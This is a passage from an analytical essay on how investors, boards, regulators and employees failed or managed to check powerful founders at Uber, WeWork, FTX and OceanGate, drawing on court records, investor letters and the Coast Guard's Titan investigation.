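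Kalanick announced a leave of absence when the recommendations came out. A week later, in a Chicago hotel, two venture capitalists handed him a letter from Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reprints the full text. The investors praised what he had built, then asked him to resign immediately and permanently, fill two board seats with independent directors, support a board-led search for his successor, and let Uber hire a proper chief financial officer. He resigned that evening.

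The five firms held about 40% of the votes to Kalanick's 16%, but this did not let them dismiss him. In a 2016 voting agreement, they had promised to elect whomever he chose for three of the board's eleven seats. Those three seats were still empty, as was a fourth. Fortune (2017) listed the seven sitting directors as Kalanick, his co-founder, an early employee, three investors or outside figures, and an independent director who had joined that week. If Kalanick had filled his three seats, the board would have had ten members, and he and his appointees would have needed only one more vote to block his dismissal.

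The investors' leverage came from what they could do outside the boardroom. Benchmark later told the court that it had refrained from suing Kalanick for fraud, and from joining a public campaign to remove him, because of promises he made when he resigned. Such a fight would have made it harder for Uber to hire senior people or prepare for a stock market listing. Kalanick said he had accepted the request to resign "so that Uber can go back to building", according to The Daily Beast's *Travis Kalanick Resigns as Uber CEO*.

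The letter is also evidence against the view that Uber's directors simply weren't told about its problems. In it, the investors complained that the company had "intentionally operated without a properly qualified executive" in the top finance job for over two years. Bill Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, was on the board throughout that time. The directors almost certainly knew that a company worth about $70bn had no qualified finance chief, and they evidently tolerated it while the company was growing.

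### Benchmark's lawsuit over three board seats

Kalanick remained a director, and in August 2017 Benchmark sued him in Delaware, where Uber was incorporated, over the June 2016 expansion of the board from eight seats to eleven. Holders of a special class of shares already chose four of the eight directors, and Benchmark said Kalanick and his allies controlled that class. The expansion gave him a personal right to fill the three new seats, even if he lost his job. Benchmark had agreed to the expansion but now argued that he had obtained its consent by fraud.

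Its best-documented example concerned Otto, a self-driving vehicle start-up founded by an engineer who had just left Google. Kalanick presented the purchase to the board in April 2016. Uber had already hired investigators to check whether the engineer had taken confidential files, and Benchmark said that nobody told it about their interim findings before it agreed to the new board seats. In a separate case, Uber stated that the engineer had told Kalanick and others in March 2016 about five discs containing Google information. Uber said Kalanick had told him not to bring any of it to the company. Waymo, Google's former self-driving unit, sued Uber in 2017, and they settled in 2018.

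Kalanick called Benchmark's suit "a fabrication" and accused the firm of threats and a secret campaign against him, as Fortune (2017) reported. Part of Benchmark's case is also hard to reconcile with the letter it had signed seven weeks earlier. The investors proposed in that June letter that he keep one of the three board seats, but in August Benchmark asked the court to remove him from it. Benchmark's complaint about the other two seats is more convincing, because Kalanick had promised in writing to choose independent people whom nearly all the directors approved, then told Benchmark he was "not ready to sign" an agreement to that effect.

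Benchmark dropped the suit in early 2018, after the Japanese technology group SoftBank bought a large stake in Uber, so no court decided whether Kalanick had deceived Benchmark. Benchmark also had an interest in saying that it had known nothing, because it had a director on Uber's board and might otherwise have looked negligent.

### A data breach that stayed secret

Investors also removed Kalanick before the directors' critics knew about one of the worst episodes. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of some 57 million passengers and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who find security flaws, and had them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The theft stayed hidden until November 2017, when Uber dismissed Sullivan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former Uber CSO found guilty of covering up 2016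 data breach* (2022).

A federal jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of concealing a felony and of obstructing proceedings of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that was examining Uber's data security. He received three years' probation. An appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November (*United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, McKeown, 2025). In March 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the trial judge should have told jurors to look for a closer link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding.

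The breach shows how one official can keep a regulator uninformed, but it is a poor example of colleagues being too frightened to speak to their leader. Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* reports that Sullivan's lawyer told the appeal judges Sullivan had kept Kalanick informed. Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* also says that Sullivan told the chief executive, but not the company's general counsel, about the "contract" with the hackers. If the lawyer was right, the bad news reached Kalanick but went no further. The verdict did not settle what Kalanick knew, and prosecutors never charged him.

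Uber revealed the breach five months after Kalanick resigned, under his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi. A successor has less reason to protect a predecessor's secrets, so replacing a leader can help expose them even if the new one is no more cautious. Uber later paid $148m to settle with all 50 states and Washington, DC, over the breach.

### Did the risks build a lasting business?

Kalanick's defenders can point out that Uber survived. Even the investors who removed him credited him with building a company that had "transformed the world's idea of transportation". Uber raised $8.1bn when it listed in 2019 and reported its first annual operating profit for 2023. A founder who waited for permission in every city might have failed or built only a small taxi-booking firm.

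This argument is strong for Uber's early entry into cities, where speed mattered because passengers wanted the app with the most drivers and drivers wanted the one with the most passengers. Uber's smaller rival Lyft raised $2.34bn in its own 2019 listing, according to Fortune's *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann to Get Its IPO Back* (2019). That fits the idea that aggression helped Uber. But Lyft is a poor example of a cautious competitor, because it also started before regulators had settled the rules, and it operated in far fewer countries than Uber.

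The argument is much weaker for the other risks. Uber would not have lost its market by disciplining a manager, hiring a qualified finance chief or reporting a data theft. Greyball is harder to judge. It may have kept Uber running in cities that would otherwise have shut it down, but if so, part of the gain came from evading officials whose job was to enforce the law. The profits also arrived six years after Kalanick left. They show that his company could last, but they fit equally well with the view that it lasted because investors replaced him in time.

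### What WeWork disclosed in 2019

WeWork took long leases on office buildings, refitted them and rented the space out for shorter periods. In the first half of 2019 it lost $904m on revenue of around $1.5bn, according to Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO*. It needed outside money to keep growing and planned to raise it by selling shares to the public.

In August 2019, WeWork's parent, The We Company, filed its *S-1*, the detailed prospectus required for a US listing. It showed that Neumann's supervoting shares carried 20 votes each and that he would control more than half of all votes. If he died or became permanently disabled, his wife would help choose the next chief executive.

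WeWork had also done business with Neumann personally. It leased space from landlords in which he held, or had once held, a significant stake, and paid a company he controlled about $5.9m in stock for rights to the word "We". Fortune (2019) reported that he had a credit line of up to $500m backed by his shares. According to Calcalist's *WeWork's Prospectus*, he had already realised $700m from his shares. A founder who has taken out that much money has less to lose if a later gamble fails, although Neumann still had a very large stake.

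WeWork's directors knew about these arrangements, since a majority of a company's directors must sign such a prospectus. But they lacked authority over a founder with most of the votes. The We Company also disclosed leases with landlords in which other board members had significant interests, and these dealings may have made those members reluctant to object to the founder's.

### The failed listing

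Unlike Uber's backers, investors in WeWork's listing could refuse to buy shares, and they had reason to care about Neumann's control. WeWork had hoped to raise about $3.5bn from them, and on 13 August its lenders had committed up to $6bn more. The company's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in a letter that it expected this loan when the listing was complete (Skadden, 2019). Up to about $9.5bn therefore depended on whether new investors would buy the stock.

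*WeWork's Latest Idea to Save Its Troubled IPO* (Davis, Tan and Natarajan, 2019) reported that investors were reluctant and that even some of WeWork's own bankers hesitated. Neumann returned the $5.9m. On 13 September the company cut the votes on each of his special shares from 20 to 10, barred his family from the board and gave directors the power to remove him (Axios, *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO*, 2019). He also agreed to hand over his profits from property deals with the company.

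Cutting Neumann's special shares from 20 votes each to 10 weakened his control much less than it seemed to. In the rescue that followed, those shares made up 14.1% of the company. If every other share carried one vote, a stake of that size would hold about 77% of the votes at 20 votes per share and 62% at 10. He would have lost his majority only at six or fewer. The board's new power to dismiss him was therefore fragile, because he could still replace the directors who used it. One critic told Fortune (2019) that the changes left the "essential control problem" in place.

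Investors seem to have agreed. WeWork's last private valuation had been $47bn, but by mid-September reports suggested the listing might value it at less than $15bn (Ali, 2019, *WeWork’s Valuation Continues To Dwindle Down*). Neumann resigned on 24 September, saying scrutiny of him had become a distraction. WeWork withdrew the listing six days later, and by early October its board was looking for ways to avoid running out of cash.

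### The price of Neumann's votes

SoftBank, which had invested in WeWork since 2017 and already had two seats on its board, rescued the company. *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020), a Delaware judge's opinion, describes the agreement of 22 October 2019. SoftBank would provide $1.5bn in new equity and up to $5.05bn in loans, and would offer to buy up to $3bn of shares from Neumann and other holders at no less than $19.19 each. Neumann gave the board the votes on his special shares, and SoftBank gained the right to name five of WeWork's ten directors.

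Neumann's voting majority had not protected his job, but he could still refuse to give it up without payment. SoftBank had leverage too, because it could let the company run short of money. WeWork's employees had less leverage. Many had also expected to sell shares in SoftBank's offer, but they lost that chance when SoftBank cancelled it in April 2020, saying several conditions had not been met.

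Two WeWork directors, Bruce Dunlevie and Lewis Frankfort, had the company sue SoftBank, and Neumann sued separately. Axios' *WeWork board sues SoftBank* (2020) reported that the directors accused SoftBank of "buyer's remorse". In December 2020 the judge let the company's contract claim proceed but dismissed its claim that SoftBank had breached a controlling shareholder's duties. The parties settled before trial.

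WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Neumann's expansion had left it with expensive long leases, but other people had run the company for four years, and the pandemic had emptied offices. Neumann said the company had failed since 2019 to take advantage of a product people wanted. The bankruptcy is weaker evidence against him than the cash crisis of October 2019, which came within weeks of his departure and followed directly from a plan he had led.

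### What moved the investors

At Uber, investors responded to conduct after it became public and began to threaten the value of their shares. In their letter, they cited harassment, the Waymo lawsuit and Greyball, and warned that Uber's "operations and reputation will continue to erode". They did not mention a shortage of cash. At WeWork, the threat was to the company's financing. Earlier investors had paid high prices despite Neumann's leases and voting power, which became intolerable only when new investors would not pay.

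This difference probably explains why Neumann lasted only 41 days after the prospectus, while Kalanick lasted 121 days after Fowler published her account. Uber's investors had to organise themselves and persuade a founder who could fight back. Neumann's votes could not make anyone buy WeWork's shares, and the company's problem worsened each week that buyers stayed away.

Neither board publicly challenged its founder until outsiders had learned enough to object. Outsiders learned about Uber from a former employee, journalists and a competitor's lawsuit, and about WeWork from a legally required disclosure. Benchmark had a partner on both boards, Gurley at Uber and Dunlevie at WeWork, so a lack of experienced investors is unlikely to explain the delay. A venture capital firm has good reasons to wait while a company's value is rising, because a public quarrel would hurt its investment and founders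 of other promising start-ups might turn it away.

Investor pressure does check founder control, but it comes late and protects outsiders only when harm to them also endangers the investment. It can also help a leader regain power, as in 2023, when OpenAI's investors pressed for the return of its dismissed leader. Investor pressure is weakest against a founder who doesn't need new money or can raise it on his own terms. WeWork gave its board the power to dismiss Neumann under pressure from reluctant buyers, whereas SpaceX went public with Musk still controlling whether he could be dismissed.

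## FTX: a founder with no working board

Kalanick and Neumann lost their jobs because a few investors with large stakes could put pressure on them. No outside investor had that much influence at FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, owned about 75% of the main company, and some 600 outside investors shared the rest. No investor apart from the co-founders held more than 2% of any part of the group. Bankman-Fried also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency for its owners' profit. These figures come from the *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), a sworn statement to the bankruptcy court by the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried when FTX failed in November 2022.

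### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried described his attitude to risk in public, whereas researchers usually have to infer an executive's from stock options or press coverage. Ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) asked him in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* whether he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He said he was. Cowen then asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about a gamble's average result, not how widely the results vary. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

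Cowen tested this with a hypothetical game that has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. The player can keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried asked to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. He never said outright that he would play, but he accepted the hypothetical and defended continuing. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

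Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Number of Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

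The average payoff keeps rising because the prize grows faster than the chance of winning it shrinks. A risk-neutral player therefore never has a reason to stop, even though he will almost certainly lose everything if he keeps playing. His arithmetic is correct, so anyone who refuses to play must believe that losing the first Earth matters more than gaining a second.

People who bet repeatedly can avoid ruin by staking only part of their money each time. The Kelly rule is a standard formula for the stake that makes a fund grow fastest in the long run. At these odds, that stake is 2% of the fund, and ten straight losses would still leave 82% of the money. But the expected gain over ten rounds is 0.4%, compared with 22% from staking everything each time, so a strictly risk-neutral player would still stake everything.

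Risk neutrality is easier to defend for a philanthropist than for someone who spends money on himself, because a tenth hospital may help as many people as the first, while a tenth house adds little to its owner's happiness. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being spent extremely effectively. If a thousand donors with equal funds each played one independent round, together they would very probably end up with close to the expected total. But if each kept playing for ten rounds, there would be about a 30% chance that all thousand had lost everything.

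The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Bankman-Fried that risk-neutral philanthropists might eventually become the richest people in the world. He replied that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented "amongst the most and maybe least successful". Adams and colleagues found a similar pattern in founder-led companies, where both very good and very bad results were more common.

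The argument also changes when the money belongs to someone else. Suppose a founder secretly stakes $100 of a customer's money at Cowen's odds, returns the $100 if he wins and keeps the profit. He expects to gain $51, while the customer expects to lose $49. A utilitarian who adds the two together counts a $2 gain, but the customer never agreed to the bet and gets none of the winnings.

### The colleagues who left Alameda in 2018

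Before FTX existed, some of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had objected to how he handled risk. Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder of Alameda, wrote on Twitter after FTX collapsed that she and a group of others had left Alameda in April 2018, partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics. Michael Lewis, who followed Bankman-Fried for his book *Going Infinite* (2023), describes a quarrel over some $4m of cryptocurrency that Alameda could not find. The cryptocurrency later turned up at another exchange, so the critics were right that the firm had lost track of its money, though it had not been stolen.

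Bankman-Fried did not mention these departures to Cowen, though he admitted that he had managed badly. He said he would have given himself an A as a manager before he started Alameda, but now thought he had deserved perhaps a B-minus. He had coped while things went well but had "no idea" what to do when two employees disagreed and talking didn't help. His solution was to give one person the final call and make sure everyone knew who it was, so that no "civil war" could break out. He acknowledged that this had downsides. The arrangement settles disputes, but it leaves the losing side with no one to appeal to when the person with the final call is the problem.

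Time magazine reported in 2023 that people who had left Alameda warned about Bankman-Fried's conduct to several leaders of effective altruism, a charitable movement he supported. Those leaders could decline his donations or stop praising him, but they had no power over Alameda or FTX. The warning was about careless management and risk at a small trading firm. It could not have been about FTX's customer deposits, because the exchange did not open until May 2019.

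The split was still a useful warning to potential investors, who could have called the people who left and asked what records they had been unable to get. It would have justified demanding an independent director and audited accounts, but not an accusation of theft. Alameda's later profits probably made the critics look too timid, though a run of lucky bets would have had the same effect. Many outsiders admired Bankman-Fried's taste for risk. Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, as a positive example of an ambitious, high-impact career. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

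### The collapse, day by day

By autumn 2022 Alameda had taken billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers, so FTX could not repay them all when they rushed to withdraw their deposits. It failed nine days after outsiders first saw Alameda's finances.

- **2 November:** The news site CoinDesk described a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Much of the firm's apparent wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created.
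- **6 November:** Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, said it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX.
- **8 November:** FTX stopped paying withdrawals. Binance announced a non-binding agreement to buy it.
- **9 November:** Binance abandoned the purchase.
- **10 November:** The securities regulator of the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, froze the assets of its local subsidiary.
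- **11 November:** Bankman-Fried agreed to resign at about 4.30 a.m. New York time, after negotiating with senior colleagues and consulting lawyers and his father. Ray took over and put most of the group into bankruptcy. The same day, someone moved at least $372m of cryptocurrency out of the group without authorisation.
- **14 November:** The parent company of FTX's American exchange also filed for bankruptcy.

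Even after the company ran out of money, Bankman-Fried's colleagues had to persuade him to step down. Ray wrote that executives outside Bankman-Fried's inner circle first learned of the problems in those last days. He believed that many employees, including some senior ones, had not known about the shortfall or the mixing of funds.

### What Ray found

Ray had managed the remains of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". His declaration is sworn evidence from someone who had run FTX for six days, not a court's finding. He had reason to stress how bad things were, since he was asking the court for emergency powers, but most of what he described was simple to check.

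Ray understood that many of the group's companies, especially those in Antigua and the Bahamas, had never held a board meeting. The group had no accounting department of its own and no accurate list of its bank accounts. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Ray could not compile a complete list of employees. Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted messages automatically, and encouraged employees to do the same.

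More seriously, FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of its liquidation process. Exchanges that lend to traders normally use this process to sell a borrower's holdings automatically when they no longer cover the loan. Ray also found software that concealed the misuse of customer funds. Alameda's own accounts for September 2022 listed about $4.1bn in loans to insiders and their companies, or about 30% of the assets it claimed to have. Bankman-Fried had received $1bn of these loans.

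Two of the four parts of the group had audit opinions for 2021, but Ray advised the court not to rely on the audited accounts. The last balance sheet for the main exchange and its subsidiaries showed $2.26bn in assets and $0.47bn in liabilities. It left out customers' cryptocurrency deposits, which the exchange owed back to them. A director who read only those figures would have thought the business was sound.

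Bankman-Fried evidently understood what such checks were for. FTX's customers needed much the same protection he described to Cowen for holders of stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. He said issuers could offer a safe product if they held a dollar for every token and had auditors confirm that the money was in the bank.

### What the courts decided

A federal jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Three of his closest deputies had pleaded guilty and testified that he told them to use customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. Bankman-Fried admitted mistakes in running FTX but testified that he had never stolen funds. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11bn. Kaplan put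 the losses at about $8bn for customers, $1.7bn for investors and $1.3bn for lenders, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). He also said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

In his appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan should have let him show that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. Three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument in June 2026. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), they held that the fraud was complete once customers' deposits went to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to repay them. The judges relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that prosecutors can prove this kind of fraud without showing that the defendant meant to cause a loss.

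On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction (Varona, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). In his petition, he argues that FTX was only "temporarily illiquid", that customers have since got their money back with substantial interest, and that the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The court was expected to decide before the end of the year whether to hear the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He has also sought a presidential pardon, which the White House has publicly declined to give.

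The repayments count in his favour on the size of the final loss, but they are a poor defence of the gamble. The bankruptcy court valued customers' claims at November 2022 prices, so those who had held bitcoin missed its later rise. Even if a bet with someone else's money pays off, the owner has faced a risk they did not agree to.

### Appetite for risk, fraud and missing oversight

Bankman-Fried could have acted on his views about risk without deceiving anyone, by gambling only with his own fortune and money from investors who knew those views. Alameda could still have failed, but FTX would have had its customers' deposits.

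At sentencing, Judge Kaplan connected the fraud to risk-taking, saying that Bankman-Fried knew what he did was wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*). If Kaplan was right, the error was partly overconfidence about those odds. But the jury did not have to decide whether a philosophy of risk had led Bankman-Fried to deceive anyone, and many people share his views on expected value without misusing customers' deposits.

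The evidence about oversight is better, because one part of the group was subject to it. LedgerX, an American derivatives business that FTX owned, was licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang controlled access to the digital assets of the main businesses, but not LedgerX's. Ray judged LedgerX solvent, and it held about $303m of the $564m in cash he could trace across the group. The main exchange company had less than $3m. The comparison is imperfect, since LedgerX was smaller and did a different kind of business. But Bankman-Fried controlled both companies, so his appetite for risk cannot explain why LedgerX kept its money and the exchange did not.

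An ordinary board might not have stopped Bankman-Fried. He falsified records, and directors at Uber and WeWork tolerated serious problems they knew about. A board would have helped most by requiring someone independent of Alameda to hold customers' assets and compare them daily with what FTX owed.

The missing controls are also the part of the FTX case that applies best to honest companies. A founder with no accounting department and no list of bank accounts could promise in good faith to repay every customer and still be unable to. FTX is much weaker evidence that a large appetite for risk would have ruined an honest company, because the fraud and the missing controls are enough to explain the collapse. The silence of frightened colleagues explains little of the collapse, since the deputies who knew about the missing money were taking instructions from Bankman-Fried.

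The Cowen interview shows that a leader can sincerely accept a 49% chance of destroying everything and say so when asked. The directors of an AI developer can ask candidates for chief executive the same question.

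## OceanGate: a safety critic dismissed and a fatal failure

Unlike Sam Bankman-Fried, who gambled with other people's money, Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of the submersible company OceanGate, risked his passengers' lives and his own. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting the company's vessel Titan towards the wreck of the Titanic when its hull imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing all five people aboard.

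The fullest account is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), which followed a two-year inquiry with nine days of public hearings. Its conclusions are investigators' findings rather than court rulings, and federal law bars litigants from using them as evidence in civil suits. Rush died in the implosion and cannot respond to them. An OceanGate spokesperson offered condolences to the families and said the company had wound down and cooperated fully, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

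### A lighter hull and the case against certification

OceanGate's first submersible was made of steel. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society that checks vessels' design and construction against published rules, had "classed" it. Rush wanted to reach the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, but specialist manufacturers charged more than OceanGate could afford, so he decided to build his own vessel.

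An engineer from the bureau told investigators that hulls for depths beyond 1,000 metres are typically spheres, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. A sphere usually holds three people at most. OceanGate built a cylinder for five, made it from carbon fibre to save weight and shipping costs, and glued it to titanium ends. It never properly analysed how many dives such a hull could survive. Instead, Rush relied on sensors that measured strain and listened for cracking. Employees said a pilot was supposed to abandon a dive after 30 to 50 noises, but investigators found no written rule and no dive abandoned for this reason. A University of Washington engineer who had worked on the project said the sensors could help staff judge, between dives, whether the hull was still fit, but could not predict a failure during a dive.

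Rush publicly defended the lack of certification. In a 2019 blog post, "Why Isn't Titan Classed?", OceanGate argued that operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea, so certifying a hull does little to reduce the main danger. It also argued that explaining every new idea to an outside body before trying it would slow innovation. Rush told Smithsonian magazine that year that regulation had made commercial submersibles "obscenely safe" but had also stopped them from improving.

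The argument about operators' mistakes is weak. Certified hulls seldom fail partly because certifiers reject bad ones, so their record is little evidence that an uncertified hull is safe. The complaint about slow rules is stronger. Industry leaders told investigators that the Coast Guard's 150-foot limit for inspected passenger submersibles discouraged new ventures and might tempt operators to ignore the rules. But a company that finds outside approval too slow can still test thoroughly by itself. Apart from trials in a pressure chamber, the hull that later imploded made only 11 test dives before it carried passengers to the Titanic, none deeper than 170 metres, where the pressure is about 4% of that at the wreck.

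OceanGate made the vessel's record look longer by counting 49 dives in an earlier hull that it had scrapped. Past dives are also weak evidence of safety. A hull with a 5% chance of imploding on each deep dive would have a 60% chance of surviving ten. Repeated pressure can also weaken carbon fibre, so the risk may grow with each dive.

### Lochridge's inspection report

David Lochridge became OceanGate's director of marine operations in 2016, responsible for the safety of crew and clients. He began inspecting the first Titan hull in December 2017. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and wrote that nobody should use the vessel in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them.

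The next day Lochridge spent two hours with the engineering director, the chief operating officer, a human resources representative and Rush. He asked for more tests of the hull and objected to Rush's plan to test it at Titanic depths with people inside. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said he had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the right way to proceed was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take".

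OceanGate dismissed Lochridge on 23 January, citing the "impasse" over the hull. A chief executive may sometimes have to dismiss a manager who disagrees with him, but nobody independent of Rush then decided which of them was right. The U.S. Coast Guard found no formal response to the 26 items. OceanGate did take one precaution Lochridge would have wanted when it lowered the empty vessel to 4,000 metres on a line that June. But people had been making shallow dives in it since February, and from August they went deeper, reaching 2,487 metres by early December.

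### What the federal complaint achieved

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He relied on the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seafarers who report such concerns. He first had to show that he was a seafarer, and sent OSHA his job description, as emails in the U.S. Coast Guard's *CG-004 OSHA- Emails and Attachments* record show.

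OSHA's investigator emailed the U.S. Coast Guard about the case on 26 February. The official he wrote to never received the message, according to a later forensic search, and no one else there acted on the complaint. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. In June OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had broken a confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA. The investigator told the Coast Guard that the suit was "a big red flag", but he had a backlog and never began the investigation. Washington State then had no law against suits meant to intimidate people who complain to the government, because its supreme court had struck one down in 2015 and legislators did not replace it until 2021.

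Lochridge withdrew the complaint on 13 December 2018, citing the emotional toll of the legal fight and the lack of progress. A day earlier, Rush had taken Titan to 3,939 metres alone.

The complaint achieved nothing before the accident. Investigators think early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon the Titanic trips, which is plausible but far from certain. OSHA could have judged whether Lochridge's dismissal was lawful, but it had no expertise in carbon-fibre hulls. OceanGate also replaced the hull he had inspected, so repairing all 26 items might not have saved the replacement.

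The same law has helped other seafarers. The U.S. Department of Labor (2024) describes a case in which the shipping company Maersk Line Limited dismissed a seaman who had reported safety concerns to the Coast Guard. OSHA investigated and found against the company, which agreed after a three-day hearing to compensate him and change its reporting policy. After the Titan disaster, OSHA began sending such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor year-round.

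### The industry's letter

People outside OceanGate had been worried for some time. The University of Washington's applied physics laboratory withdrew from the project after Rush and his engineering director dismissed its concerns about materials in the thruster controls. Boeing also declined to take part after OceanGate did not follow recommendations in its feasibility study. OceanGate continued to advertise such partnerships.

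In early 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter to Rush warning that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation*, an online archive of exhibits, dates the letter to 27 March. Many of the signatories belonged to the Marine Technology Society, which decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter, but Rush received a draft. He telephoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to say he was leaving the society, and the chairman replied that Rush couldn't leave because he had never paid to join.

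In emails that the BBC published in 2023, Rush complained to Rob McCallum, who led deep-sea expeditions, that established companies were using safety arguments to keep out newcomers. Competitors do sometimes behave that way, and an outsider in 2018 might have struggled to tell who was right. A classification society could have examined the hull, which would have made the critics' motives irrelevant.

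### An engineer refuses to approve the hull

In April 2019 Karl Stanley, an experienced submersible operator, joined a test dive to 3,760 metres and heard noises that he compared to gunshots. He emailed Rush that the noises suggested a worsening flaw in one part of the hull, and asked what would determine whether the dives continued. Rush answered that he planned up to five more dives, partly to gather acoustic data.

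Tony Nissen, the engineering director, had attended the meeting with Lochridge the year before. He testified that in spring 2019 he refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition because the hull was flexing too much, and that his refusal forced Rush to schedule more tests. On 29 May a pilot inspecting the vessel found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. OceanGate called off the expedition. In a letter to customers, it blamed the loss of its support ship, did not mention the crack and declined to give refunds for the time being.

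OceanGate dismissed Nissen in July. He testified that Rush told him over lunch that two directors thought he should have known about the hull. Nissen recalled Rush saying that either Rush or Nissen had to go, and adding, "It's not going to be me."

### The last season

OceanGate used a second hull for dives to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface at the end of its eightieth dive, those aboard heard a loud bang. Investigators believe that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. A contractor passed on passengers' worries about the noise and raised her own about navigation. She said a manager replied that she lacked an "explorer mindset" and that "we're cowboys". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

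The sensors had picked up the damage, but staff plotted the strain on the hull against time, which hid the change. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that if they had plotted it against depth, they would have seen that the hull behaved differently after that dive. The dive log also recorded far more noises than in 2021. For dives 75 to 83, investigators found no acoustic signals from three of the eight sensors, although a former engineering director said that all eight had been working.

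That director left in early 2023 because, he testified, safety was "being compromised way too much". Rush did not replace him. By then OceanGate was asking staff to postpone their pay, and Rush had lent it $1.85m within a year. Titan had sat uncovered in a Newfoundland car park from July to February, in temperatures from −17°C to 29°C. The yard had quoted $1,750 for a cover, while a passenger's place on a dive cost $250,000.

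Rush was presumably as willing to take risks in 2019 as in 2023. But in 2019 he asked for the approval of Nissen, an engineer who could refuse, and in 2023 nobody held that job. The two cases also differ in other ways, since the first hull had a visible crack and the company had less money by the end. Nissen also has an interest in describing his refusal as decisive. Still, his account fits the sequence of events, and it suggests that an engineer's authority to refuse mattered more than the freedom to complain.

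The case only partly supports the idea that bad relations cause crises by silencing colleagues. Lochridge, Stanley, Nissen and the letter's signatories all got their warnings to Rush, and he overruled them or carried on regardless. Bad relations did more damage by driving out the people who could have interpreted the next warning. By the final season, the remaining staff and contractors had neither the experience nor the seniority to challenge him.

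The best evidence that Rush believed the hull was safe is that he was at the controls himself. Investigators blamed "overconfidence" along with financial pressure. But he also deceived people. He had hidden the crack from customers, and the U.S. Coast Guard found that he obtained his captain's licence by claiming that Titan measured 26 tons, when a later estimate put it at four. An overconfident leader may deceive others because he is sure they would stop a good project, much as Kim and colleagues suggested in their study of share-price crashes. Requiring leaders to share the danger would not have helped, since Rush already did.

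### What the Marine Board concluded

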